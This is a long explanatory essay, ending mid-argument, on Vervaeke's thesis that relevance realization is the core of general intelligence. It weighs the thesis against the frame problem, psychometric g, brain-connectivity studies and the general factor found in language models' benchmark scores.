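# John Vervaeke's thesis that relevance realization is the core of general intelligence, and what it implies for AI

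## The problem of relevance and Vervaeke's proposed solution

Relevance realization is the process by which an agent comes to treat some features of a situation as important and ignores the rest. The term comes from John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, who argues that this process is at the core of general intelligence. For example, a driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road because a child may run after it. The driver ignores the colour of the parked cars and the song on the radio without having to consider them and rule them out.

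Vervaeke directs the University of Toronto's cognitive science program and studies reasoning, insight and the psychology of wisdom, according to his staff profile, *John Vervaeke*, on the university's website. Many people outside the university know him from his YouTube lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. He developed the theory with Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, a former student who became a prominent AI researcher. *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) argued that the same unexplained ability appears throughout cognitive science and offered "the beginnings of a theory" of it. A 2013 chapter with the psychometrist Leo Ferraro, listed in Vervaeke's University of Toronto CV, extended the theory to the brain and linked it to the general ability underlying performance on intelligence tests.

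### The frame problem

The theory responds to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces the problem to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who raised it in 1969 as a question about logic. They asked how a program that reasons about a changing world can deal efficiently with everything an action doesn't change. If a robot moves a cup, the program has to record the cup's new position and also infer that the cup is still blue and the table is still standing. Nobody can write a separate axiom for everything that stays the same. Logicians, including Murray Shanahan, have largely solved this version of the problem.

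Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, that of how an agent decides which facts and consequences to consider without checking them all. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, counts six versions of it. Daniel Dennett's story of the bomb robot is still the best introduction. A robot needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and comes with it. The robot knew where the bomb was but had not inferred that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant before it acts. It is still outside the room, working through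 thousands of irrelevant consequences in order to ignore them, when the bomb goes off.

That last robot's criterion of relevance doesn't help, because the robot applies it to everything. People seem to ignore most things without looking at them first. In the Vervaeke Foundation's *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, a symposium talk at Leiden, Vervaeke follows Shanahan in separating the logical problem from the problem of how to ignore things without checking each one, and he applies his theory only to the second.

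### Three difficulties in solving problems

In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic formal description of problem solving, a problem has a starting state, a goal state, a set of operations that turn one state into another, and constraints on which operations the solver may use. A solution is a sequence of permitted operations that leads from the starting state to the goal state.

The problem with this picture is combinatorial explosion. If a solver has F operations available at each step and needs D steps, there are F^D possible paths. In Vervaeke's example, a chess game with about 30 legal moves at each turn and about 60 turns has 30^60 paths, or roughly 4.2 × 10^88, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10^80. No brain or computer can check them all. Newell and Simon's answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that confines the search to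 a promising region. But a heuristic fixes in advance where the solver looks. A narrow one is quick but fails whenever the solution lies elsewhere, and widening it brings back the large search it was meant to avoid. Chow reviews several attempts to solve the frame problem with heuristics and finds that they miss an important part of it.

The 10^88 possible paths through a chess game are weaker evidence for Vervaeke than they appear. Chess programs now beat every human player. In the leading ones, a neural network scores positions and the search concentrates on the branches that score well, so the program ignores nearly all of the paths. It can learn to do this because the board, the moves and the meaning of checkmate never change, which lets it play millions of practice games that each end in a clear result. The case for a special problem of relevance therefore has to rest on problems whose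 options and goals are not defined in advance.

Most problems in life are ill-defined, meaning that their starting point, goal or permitted steps are not given in advance. For example, people tend to say that a good essay covers the key material or makes the important points, but "key" and "important" here just mean "relevant". Copying what worked in similar cases doesn't avoid the problem, because any two things are alike in endless ways (a lighthouse and a violin both weigh less than the Moon) and only the relevant similarities help. Shopping is also ill-defined. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a buyer may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability and supporting the seller, that the list grows the longer one thinks about it, and that nobody can state how much each item should count. The buyer has to turn this into a manageable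 choice before using any method of choosing.

Sometimes the solver formulates the problem badly. The standard demonstration is the mutilated chessboard, which Craig Kaplan and Simon used in experiments on insight. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, will cover it. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62? Most people treat this as a question about arrangement and start laying dominoes in their heads, but there are too many arrangements to try. The intact board alone has nearly 13 million complete coverings.

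The solution is to notice colour. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement of dominoes can cover the board. A computer could establish this for one board by brute force, but the colour argument applies to every board with an even number of squares to a side.

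The solver could see the colours from the start but only later began to treat them as relevant, and nothing in the original formulation suggested doing so. Vervaeke concludes that relevance realization operates mainly in how people formulate problems, and that it must be able to revise its own results.

### Why representations and rules come too late

Cognitive science usually explains mental abilities in terms of representations of the world and rules for manipulating them. Vervaeke thinks neither can explain relevance, because both already depend on it.

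The argument about representations starts from the philosopher John Searle's observation that we never represent a thing in full, but only under some aspect. To think of an object as a hammer is to select its weight, handle and hard face from an unlimited number of properties, and to group them together because they matter for driving nails. Forming a representation therefore already involves selecting what matters, so an explanation of that selection that starts with existing representations is circular.

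Wittgenstein observed that someone who follows a rule must first settle how it applies to the case at hand. "Be kind", for example, calls for different behavior at a funeral than in a driving lesson. If a further rule settles the application, that rule must be applied too, which leads to a regress. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) apply the same argument to heuristics. To pick the right heuristic, an agent must recognize what kind of problem it faces, which already requires telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. Vervaeke adds Jerry Fodor's argument that a procedure that responds only to a belief's logical form cannot track how much attention the belief deserves, because that changes from moment to moment while the logical form stays the same.

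These arguments work against any theory that puts an interpreter inside the head and leaves it unexplained. They do not show that relevance has no mechanism. A thermostat switches on the heating without first interpreting a rule. The regress stops in the same way wherever evolution or learning has shaped a system to respond without interpretation. Vervaeke accepts that there must be such a stopping point and looks for it below the level of meaning and logical form. Jaeger and colleagues later claim that no algorithm can fully capture the process, which is a stronger claim and needs additional premises.

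### The comparison with Darwinian fitness

Vervaeke also denies that there can be a scientific theory of relevance itself. Science generalizes over classes whose members share stable properties, so it can have a theory of gold but not of things that happen on Tuesdays. Relevant things also lack such shared properties. A glass of water may matter because someone is thirsty, because a curtain has caught fire, or because a laptop stands next to it, and no single property makes the water relevant in all three cases.

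Biology faced the same problem with fitness, because no trait makes an animal fit everywhere. In the YouTube lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke gives the example of the great white shark, which is well adapted to the ocean but would die within minutes in the Sahara. Darwin explained fitness by describing a process instead of listing traits. Variation and selection, repeated over generations, keep refitting organisms to their surroundings. Vervaeke wants a similar account of how thought realizes relevance, rather than a definition of what relevant things share. Fitness is a relation between an animal and its habitat, and he thinks relevance is relational in the same way. He calls it "transjective", meaning that the mind neither detects it as a property of objects nor projects it onto them.

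The comparison with Darwin makes it reasonable to look for a process but does not supply one. Darwin, by contrast, could point to variation, inheritance and selection.

### Efficiency against resiliency

In Vervaeke's version, the repeating cycle is the loop between sensing and moving, in which what an animal perceives changes how it moves, and how it moves changes what it perceives next. Variation and selection act on that loop through opponent processing, in which two coupled processes work in opposition and the balance between them shifts with circumstances. For example, the sympathetic nervous system raises arousal and the parasympathetic lowers it. Their shifting balance lets a person sleep at night and sprint when a dog attacks, whereas a constant medium level of arousal would suit neither.

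Vervaeke describes a trade-off between efficiency, which means getting results with little energy, time and attention, and resiliency, which means keeping enough variety in reserve to cope with unforeseen events. He calls these properties bioeconomic because they concern how a living body uses scarce resources and do not depend on what its thoughts are about. This is meant to keep the proposal from being circular, since a body can conserve resources without first representing anything as relevant. Any single heuristic helps in some settings and hurts in others, but two heuristics with opposite biases can correct each other.

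Vervaeke and his co-authors describe three such trade-offs. One, compression against particularization, concerns how widely a piece of learning applies. A line of best fit compresses a scatter of points. It may touch none of them, but it allows predictions about cases nobody has observed. A curve that follows the points more closely particularizes, so it captures more of this situation but carries over less well to the next. Vervaeke compares the human hand, which is passable at almost everything, with a hammer, which is excellent at one job and little use for others. During the work on the 2012 paper, Lillicrap noticed that AI researchers were already building such oppositions into their systems. Engineers give a neural network more power to find patterns, then inject noise or switch off part of it during training so that it does not fit its examples too closely.

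The trade-off between exploiting and exploring concerns time. An animal that stays at a known source of food saves effort but misses any food elsewhere, while one that always wanders may starve. The 2012 paper proposed two specific mechanisms for handling this trade-off. One is a form of learning that reinforces whatever behaviour predicts reward, with an allowance for delay. The other is inhibition of return, a tendency to avoid going straight back to a place just visited.

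The trade-off between focusing and diversifying concerns how many goals an agent pursues at once. The agent can commit its resources to one goal in the hope of a large return, or spread them across several to reduce risk. Vervaeke presents the three trade-offs as examples and expects there are others.

Such a coupling can produce sensible-looking behaviour that nobody planned. In an example with invented numbers, a forager chooses between patch A, worth 10, and patch B, worth 7. It always goes to whichever patch is currently worth more, and each patch loses 4 for one turn after a visit.

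| Turn | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | B |

The forager alternates between A and B for as long as the patches last. It has no goal of exploring and no separate process that decides when to leave A. If B's value is lowered to 5, the forager follows the same rule but stays at A forever, because A is still worth 6 even just after a visit.

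### What predictive processing adds

In 2022 Vervaeke published a paper with Brett Andersen and Mark Miller that combined the theory with predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. Some errors deserve more weight than others. A driver, for example, should trust a surprising shape less in fog than on a clear day. Predictive-processing theorists call this weight "precision", and many of them equate attention with adjusting it. The interview *Exploring the Mind* summarizes the 2022 proposal as the claim that trade-offs in precision weighting are at the heart of the ability to ignore things intelligently. Jaeger and colleagues stress error dynamics, a preference for actions and strategies that reduce errors quickly.

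In the Vervaeke Foundation talk, Vervaeke compares the division of labour between prediction and relevance realization to that between genetics and evolution in modern biology. A system that reduces surprise will run into trade-offs whether or not anyone designed it to. It can miss real patterns by reading too little into a small sample, or learn accidental ones by reading too much into it. Opposed processes form inside the system as it copes with both kinds of error.

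This gives the theory a quantity that could in principle do the balancing, but it may not explain relevance. Vervaeke recalls his dismay when the philosopher Andy Clark described precision weighting in terms of task relevance, which assumes what needs to be explained. He credits Miller with showing him that the dynamics are richer than that. *What active inference still can't do* (2025), published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, is more critical of active inference, the branch of predictive processing that covers action. It argues that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance.

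### What sets the balance

Even if the brain does trade compression against particularization, something must still determine how much of each a given moment calls for, and that already requires knowing a good deal about what is relevant. Vervaeke's own theory may therefore have the same circularity he finds in theories of representation. One can agree that intelligence consists in finding what matters without learning how to find it, or how doing it well differs from doing it badly.

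David Chapman, whose doctoral thesis in AI dealt with the same problem, says in a recorded conversation with Andrew Conner that Vervaeke's account of how relevance realization works is "probably wrong". He gives no reasons and says he does not know the work well, having read a few of the papers and watched about two of the fifty lectures. His remark shows that an informed reader can remain unconvinced, but it does not strengthen the objection.

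The forager illustrates the objection. Its switching emerged from the rule, but the penalty of 4 was set by hand. If freshly visited patches really lose 4, alternating between A at 10 and B at 7 earns an average of 8.5 a turn, while staying at A would earn 6 after the first visit. If the patches never run down and the penalty is only a built-in tendency to move, staying at A would earn 10 a turn, so alternating loses 1.5. The rule can also do badly when the depletion is real. With B at 5, the forager stays at A for 6 a turn, although alternating would earn 7.5. An opposition between two tendencies can therefore produce switching without ensuring that it is well timed.

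Vervaeke replies that no rule fixed in advance could set the balance, because the right balance depends on the environment and nobody can write a rule that anticipates every environment. The balance has to organize itself through continued contact with the world, much as arousal adjusts without any part of the body working out the correct level. On this view, the forager's penalty should rise and fall with experience.

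That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a universal formula. But a penalty that adapts must adapt to something, such as food gained, errors reduced or damage avoided, and at some rate, and "self-organizing" specifies neither. Vervaeke says that the trade-offs can be put in mathematical form, but to meet the objection he would need to state the law by which the balance shifts and predict when it will shift wrongly. Jaeger and colleagues concede a related gap, which is that the economic account assumes the agent has goals without explaining where they come from. They propose grounding goals in autopoiesis, the continual self-production by which a living thing makes and maintains its own parts. By this standard, a good balance is one that keeps the organism going, but this still doesn't explain how the organism finds that balance.

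*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much can be built from the theory as it stands. It draws on the 2012 paper to design R3CON, a system that answers questions about document collections too large for a language model to take in at once. The design uses two principles from the literature on relevance realization: relevance depends on the task, and it emerges through repeated interaction with the material. R3CON summarizes each document with the question in mind, then summarizes it again using what it found in the other documents. When asked to list Dracula's victims in Bram Stoker's novel, it first reads a newspaper report of an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. The captain's log, a separate document, records his plan to tie his hands to the wheel, so on the second reading R3CON identifies the corpse as the captain and counts him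 as a victim. All nine rival systems missed the deaths aboard that ship. On two benchmarks, R3CON beat the strongest rival by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

The result supports the two principles, which a designer could accept without the rest of the theory. R3CON does not set efficiency against resiliency, and its designers themselves fixed the number of readings at two.

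## Is relevance realization the same thing as general intelligence?

The 2013 chapter by Vervaeke and Ferraro claims more than that intelligence needs relevance realization. It argues that general intelligence simply is relevance realization, in four steps:

1. Relevance realization is central to the abilities that make something a cognitive agent, such as solving problems, categorizing things and communicating.
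2. Intelligence tests measure those abilities.
3. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, which suggests a single underlying ability, usually called general intelligence.
4. It is therefore "extremely plausible" that this ability is relevance realization.

The chapter supports the first step by pointing out that these abilities depend on one another. Solving a problem requires good categories, for example, and communicating requires both good categories and some problem solving. Whatever one ability picks out as relevant must also be relevant to the others.

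### What g measures

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human test scores at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

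Statisticians summarize the pattern with a general factor, g. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.45. A single factor reproduces these correlations if each test correlates with it at about 0.67, because 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.45. The factor then accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores, within the 40 to 50% that researchers usually find. The result is the same whatever caused the correlations.

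*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric g, the statistical factor, from psychological g, a real capacity that makes test scores correlate. The evidence for psychometric g is strong. Psychometric g predicts school and job performance, and the g factors from independently built test batteries correlate with each other above 0.95. The third step of Vervaeke and Ferraro's argument needs psychological g, which is much more controversial.

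### Explanations without a single ability

Krakauer names three theories that explain the positive manifold without any such capacity. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one of them, mutualism, in 2006. On their account, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

A simplified case with two abilities shows that this is enough. Give each person two potentials, K₁ and K₂, that vary equally and are unrelated across people. Let each ability end up at its own potential plus a quarter of the other ability's final level:

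x₁ = K₁ + x₂/4 and x₂ = K₂ + x₁/4

Solving these gives x₁ = (16K₁ + 4K₂)/15 and x₂ = (4K₁ + 16K₂)/15. The two abilities now correlate at 0.47, which is typical of human tests, even though nothing in the model represents general intelligence.

The other two, Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916 and Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory of 2016, start from the fact that any test uses many mental processes. On both theories, tests correlate because they share some of these processes, though no single process has to appear in every test. In the simplest case, if two tests each depend equally on ten independent processes and have five in common, their scores correlate at 0.5. Kovacs and Conway stress the processes that control attention and hold information in mind.

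Vervaeke could accept much of this. His point that problem solving, categorization and communication depend on one another is close to mutualism. He also describes relevance realization as a constraint on processing throughout the brain, and denies that it is a separate faculty or a central processor. It could be something all the overlapping processes do.

The argument has a gap, because its first step is about what everyone needs in order to think at all, while g is about why some people score higher than others. Everyone who takes an intelligence test has to be awake, but being awake doesn't explain why their scores differ. Relevance realization could be just as necessary and still explain few of the differences in scores. Vervaeke would have to show that people differ in how well they do it and that these differences affect their test scores.

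Relevance realization and general intelligence could also explain the same range of abilities without being the same thing. Attention and working memory contribute to problem solving, categorization and communication too, so by the same reasoning either of them could be general intelligence.

The second step also has a problem, because the case for relevance realization rests on ill-defined problems, while intelligence tests consist mostly of well-defined ones. The examiner states the question, and there is one correct answer. Vervaeke could reply that some items still leave the test-taker to work out what matters. In a matrix puzzle, for example, the test-taker has to discover whether the pattern depends on shape, shading or number. Ilić and Gignac note that tests of this kind of reasoning with unfamiliar material are among the best indicators of g in people, which gives Vervaeke's reply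 some support. But they also note that arithmetic has been the best indicator in several test batteries, and it is less clear that picking out what matters is the hard part of arithmetic.

A direct test would measure how well people reformulate ill-defined problems and check whether this predicts g better than attention and working memory do. Vervaeke and Ferraro instead looked for evidence in the brain.

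### The evidence from the brain

Groups of neurons alternate between firing in synchrony and firing out of step. Vervaeke and Ferraro suggest that synchronous firing integrates information, which they link to compression, and that asynchronous firing lets groups of neurons specialize, which they link to particularization. If so, people whose brains move more flexibly between the two should score higher on intelligence tests. The chapter cites Robert Thatcher and colleagues as having found this.

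Thatcher's team used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They measured phase shifts, the brief periods in which the relative timing of two signals changes, and phase locks, the longer periods in which it holds steady. In their recordings of children from birth to 16, shifts lasted about 30 to 70 milliseconds and locks 100 to 800. *LORETA EEG phase reset of the default mode network* reports that the team found higher scores on a standard children's IQ test where shifts were longer and locks shorter.

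This fits the idea that a less rigid brain does better, but it is a weak test of opponent processing. If the right balance depends on circumstances, a brain can go wrong by locking too little as well as too much, but Thatcher's team found a relationship that runs in one direction. The link between synchrony and compression is also a conjecture, and the chapter introduces it with "probably".

Ng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns*, studied switching on a slower timescale. They used resting brain scans of 950 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain images and test scores. People with higher g tended to hold distinct patterns of connectivity steady. Their connectivity also tended to change only slightly when moving between similar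 patterns but a lot when moving between dissimilar ones. This fits a theory of balance better than one in which more flexibility is always better. The study does not replicate Thatcher's finding, because the scanner took one image every 0.72 seconds, too slowly to detect shifts lasting a few hundredths of a second.

The chapter's other evidence is about how the brain is wired. A small-world network has many tight local clusters and enough long-range links that a signal can get from any point to any other in a few steps. Vervaeke and Ferraro see this as a compromise between regular networks, which are resilient, and random ones, which are efficient. They cite a finding by Nicolas Langer and colleagues that people whose brains are closer to a small-world network are more intelligent.

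Larger studies of the same kind have mostly failed to find this. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, analyzed resting scans of more than 2,000 people from four samples. The correlation between g and how small-world a brain was ranged from −0.01 to 0.08 and was never statistically significant. Global efficiency, a measure of how few steps separate the regions of a network, was not significantly correlated with g either. Local clustering had a small positive correlation with g, about 0.1, in some scans from two of the samples.

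The early studies on brain efficiency were small. Metzen and colleagues list three, with 19, 29 and 54 participants, and only the smallest found a link between intelligence and efficiency across the whole brain (global efficiency). In 2018, Kruschwitz and colleagues studied 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project and found no significant link between intelligence and global efficiency, path length or clustering.

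The results are compatible with a weak relationship but not a strong one, at least in scans of this type. The small-world measure is noisy, with a reliability of only about 0.26 to 0.41 when Metzen and colleagues compared repeated scans of the same people. Noise shrinks correlations, but a true correlation of 0.5 would still have shown up as roughly 0.25 to 0.3.

Two studies from 2026 are more favourable. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) combined data on the brain's physical wiring and activity patterns from 831 Human Connectome Project participants, and concluded that g depends on a small-world architecture. Kruschwitz and colleagues used data from the same project, so the disagreement is probably due more to differences in method than to differences in participants.

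*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) mapped the physical wiring of 38,824 people's brains. Efficiency and clustering both rose with g. The median standardized effect was 0.18 for networks based on the number of connections and 0.13 for networks based on how well organized the connections were. An effect of 0.18 is only about 3% of the differences in g. The number of connections also depends heavily on brain size, and correcting for each region's volume reduced the average effect for individual regions from 0.10 to 0.03.

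So brain wiring is probably related to g, but less strongly than the 2013 chapter suggested. Even a strong relationship would not be evidence for relevance realization in particular, because network neuroscience theory, the rival account that the 831-person study was designed to test, also predicts that g depends on small-world wiring.

### GPT-4's uneven scores

In April 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Vervaeke used the positive manifold to argue that the language model lacked general intelligence. He said that how well a person does on one task strongly predicts how well they do on others, whereas GPT-4's performance varied enormously. It scored near the top on university admissions tests, but he and an academic friend judged its summary and evaluation of one of his talks to be generic, at the level of an average high-school student.

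This misreads the positive manifold, which describes differences across a population, not the profile of any one member. If three AI systems scored 70, 80 and 90 on an exam and 20, 30 and 40 on essay writing, each would be 50 points worse at essays. Yet the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, because a system that does better on the exam also does better on essays by the same amount. A single system's profile, whether even or uneven, therefore can't establish or refute the pattern.

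Vervaeke's observation does support a narrower conclusion. A person who did brilliantly on admissions tests would probably also write a good summary of a lecture. If GPT-4 did brilliantly on the tests but wrote a poor summary, correlations found in people are a poor guide to what an AI system can do. But we would need scores from many AI systems to tell whether they have a general factor of their own.

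### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac ran this analysis on 3,862 language models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, after removing near-duplicates to leave 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, both well above the human figures.

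Later work has found similar results. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that a small number of factors captured the shared variation in 60 models' scores on 44 tasks, and that these factors held up when the researchers removed some models or tasks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

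Part of the reason may be that the tests are too alike, as the 156-model study concludes about its own benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac did not test spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. They call their factor "artificial general ability" because they think it may reflect acquired knowledge more than intelligence.

The models are also an unusual population because, as Krakauer points out, developers train them on overlapping internet text, build each one to improve on the last, and optimize for well-known benchmarks. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, which by itself produces positive correlations between benchmark scores. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation. It still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the effect of release date, so progress over time is only part of the explanation. Size is another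 part, since the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) correlated with the general factor at 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

The factor may also be getting weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the decline could be due to chance. Also, once every model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, there are hardly any differences left to correlate, however general the models' abilities are.

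These studies show that generality in Spearman's sense is not unique to living things, but they don't show what causes it. This is a problem for the 2013 argument. If a positive manifold is good evidence of relevance realization, then language models have it, and by this measure the evidence is stronger for them than for people. Vervaeke holds that they have it only in part. If he explains their correlations by shared training data, model size and the choice of tests, he accepts that a positive manifold can arise without full relevance realization. He would then need separate evidence that relevance realization produces the positive manifold in humans.

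### Is there one thing to identify it with?

Other researchers judge general intelligence by what a system can do. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they define general intelligence as ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). They describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert work, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on less evidence.

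Their standard does not require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike mind, so GPT-4's weak summary would be only slight evidence that it lacks general intelligence. But the standard relies on behaviour, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle give all the right replies, and nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. Vervaeke has to agree, because relevance realization is a process, and two systems could give the same answers even if only one had worked out what mattered.

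Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that general intelligence is one capacity. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but any way of listing and weighting these is arbitrary, and two reasonable weightings could rank the same two systems in opposite orders. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. On their view, neither a bizarre failure nor a high IQ score shows whether an AI has general intelligence.

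Chen and colleagues set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, calling it coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. Yet both papers treat generality as breadth and accept that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes that people would not. They disagree mainly about whether it makes sense to say that AI has now reached general intelligence, given the many ways to add up its strengths and weaknesses.

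Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more convincing about comparisons between different kinds of mind than about people. They rely on Howard Gardner's claim that human intellectual skills are only weakly related, but an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 is not weak. Gardner's list does include musical and bodily skills, which intelligence tests usually leave out. A single score is informative for people taking the usual tests, but it may be much less informative for comparing a person, an octopus and a language model.

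If they are right, there is no single capacity that relevance realization could be identical with. Vervaeke could give up the identity claim and keep most of his theory. An agent that pursues many goals in many environments cannot consider everything, so it needs some way to find the information that matters. Relevance realization is therefore required for general intelligence as Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it, and this claim does not depend on g.

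## Can a machine realize relevance?

In 2013 Vervaeke held that a software agent could realize relevance if it implemented opponent processing, the mechanism he and his co-authors had described. In April 2023 he judged that GPT-4 partly realized relevance.

### What GPT-4 learned and what it borrowed

When a neural network learns, it compresses its examples into general patterns and also adjusts to their particulars. Vervaeke compares this to evolution, with the adjustment to particulars providing variation and the compression acting as selection. GPT-4 does both on an enormous scale. It also makes predictions, as brains do according to predictive processing, but only about text. Vervaeke took its abilities as confirmation that mechanizing parts of relevance realization produces powerful intelligence.

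But he thought much of the model's success came from people. Writers mention what matters and leave out the rest. A recipe includes the oven temperature but not the kitchen tiles, so a model that learns to predict recipes will mention the temperature without working out why it matters. People had also organized much of the material that GPT-4 learned from, and human raters then steered it towards better answers. To that extent, Vervaeke said, the model imitates relevance realization but does not explain it. An account of intelligence that starts from human text cannot explain the intelligence of chimpanzees.

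The point about chimpanzees is a good argument against treating GPT-4 as a theory of intelligence, but a weaker reason to deny that GPT-4 can pick out what matters. Children also learn what matters from parents, teachers and books, and nobody thinks their judgment is fake for that reason. The test is whether the learner can apply that judgment to cases the teachers never considered.

Vervaeke's deeper objection was that nothing matters to GPT-4. A thing is always relevant *to* someone or something with needs, and GPT-4 has none. He therefore concluded that it wasn't really realizing relevance, even though it carried out some of the processes involved.

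Vervaeke did not think this would hold AI back for long. Engineers could put such models into artificial systems that maintain themselves, and one of his former students was already working on the problem. When a supporter later asked whether these machines would have to evolve over generations, as species do, Vervaeke said no, because they could adapt within a single lifetime and pass on what they learned through culture. He expected many kinds of machine, because the right trade-offs depend on the environment.

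In the lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke (2025) credited large language models with forms of generalized intelligence but held that they lack embodiment, caring and "participatory knowing". Participatory knowing is the knowledge an agent has through being a certain kind of creature in a world that fits it, as opposed to knowing facts or having skills. He criticized the current paradigm of AI and treated wise machines as something people might still want to build, although the lecture's title suggests a permanent limit.

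### Why caring might require a living thing

Autopoiesis, or self-production, is easiest to see in a cell. Enzymes speed up the reactions that supply the energy and materials for making more enzymes. The cell also builds the membrane that holds everything together. A candle flame also keeps going for a while, but it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

A cell that stops producing itself dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from toxins. It has no awareness of what it is doing, but the sugar matters to it in a way that nothing matters to a stone. In a recorded conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, *A discussion between John Vervaeke, Gregg Henriques, Justin McSweeny, and Mike Levin*, Vervaeke extends this to information, saying that a system can care about one piece of information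 more than another because it first has to take care of itself.

Today's AI systems don't maintain themselves. Heylighen points out that if a data centre lost power, the AI running there would stop, and restoring the supply would be up to the staff. He doubts that a robot body would change much, because a robot is made of hard, inert material that needs only a charged battery, while an organism has to keep its whole chemistry going.

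This explains how anything could matter at all, but it doesn't yet explain most of what people care about. A chess player can agonize over a bishop in a casual game, and a hunger striker puts a cause above staying alive. Jaeger and colleagues concede that nobody has fully worked out how the norm of staying alive connects with other norms. People can also find what is relevant to somebody else. A librarian who is bored by a topic can still pick the right book on it for a reader. Vervaeke could answer that the librarian understands the reader because he cares about things himself, but Vervaeke would then need to show that a helper that cares about nothing must do the job worse.

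After watching only thirty minutes of Vervaeke's 2023 video essay on AI, the writer Bill Benzon complained that it had too much autopoiesis and emergence in it. He tends to regard both words as stand-ins for things we don't understand. The complaint is unfair to autopoiesis in cells, where biologists can name the parts and say what each one makes. It is fairer when the word is used to connect self-production to caring about information, because that connection still needs an explanation.

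### The argument that framing is not computation

In 2024 Vervaeke put his name to a stronger claim. With the biologist Johannes Jaeger and three others, he argued that no algorithm can completely capture relevance realization. The argument depends on a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, all the possibilities are specified in advance, as they are in chess. In a large world nobody can list them. Jaeger and colleagues reason as follows:

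1. Organisms live in a large world, so the features that may turn out to be relevant cannot be listed in advance.
2. An algorithm works only inside a frame, meaning a defined set of possibilities that someone has supplied.
3. Choosing a frame by optimization requires a further frame, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do manage to frame their problems.
5. Therefore framing is not wholly algorithmic.

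A kitchen chair illustrates the first premise. People sit on it, stand on it to change a light bulb, wedge it under a door handle, or burn it for heat. The list is open-ended because each new use depends on what else is in the room and the problem at hand.

The second premise covers programs that seem to choose their own frame. A programmer can give an algorithm several frames and a rule for switching between them, but Jaeger and colleagues count the frames and the rule together as one larger frame. They say machine learning without labelled examples also works within a frame, which is implicit in its design.

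Choosing a route home illustrates the regress in the third premise. To find the best route by optimization, a program needs a list of what to count, such as time, cost, safety or scenery. If it must also find the best list the same way, it needs a set of possible lists and a way of scoring them, and it must then choose that way of scoring too.

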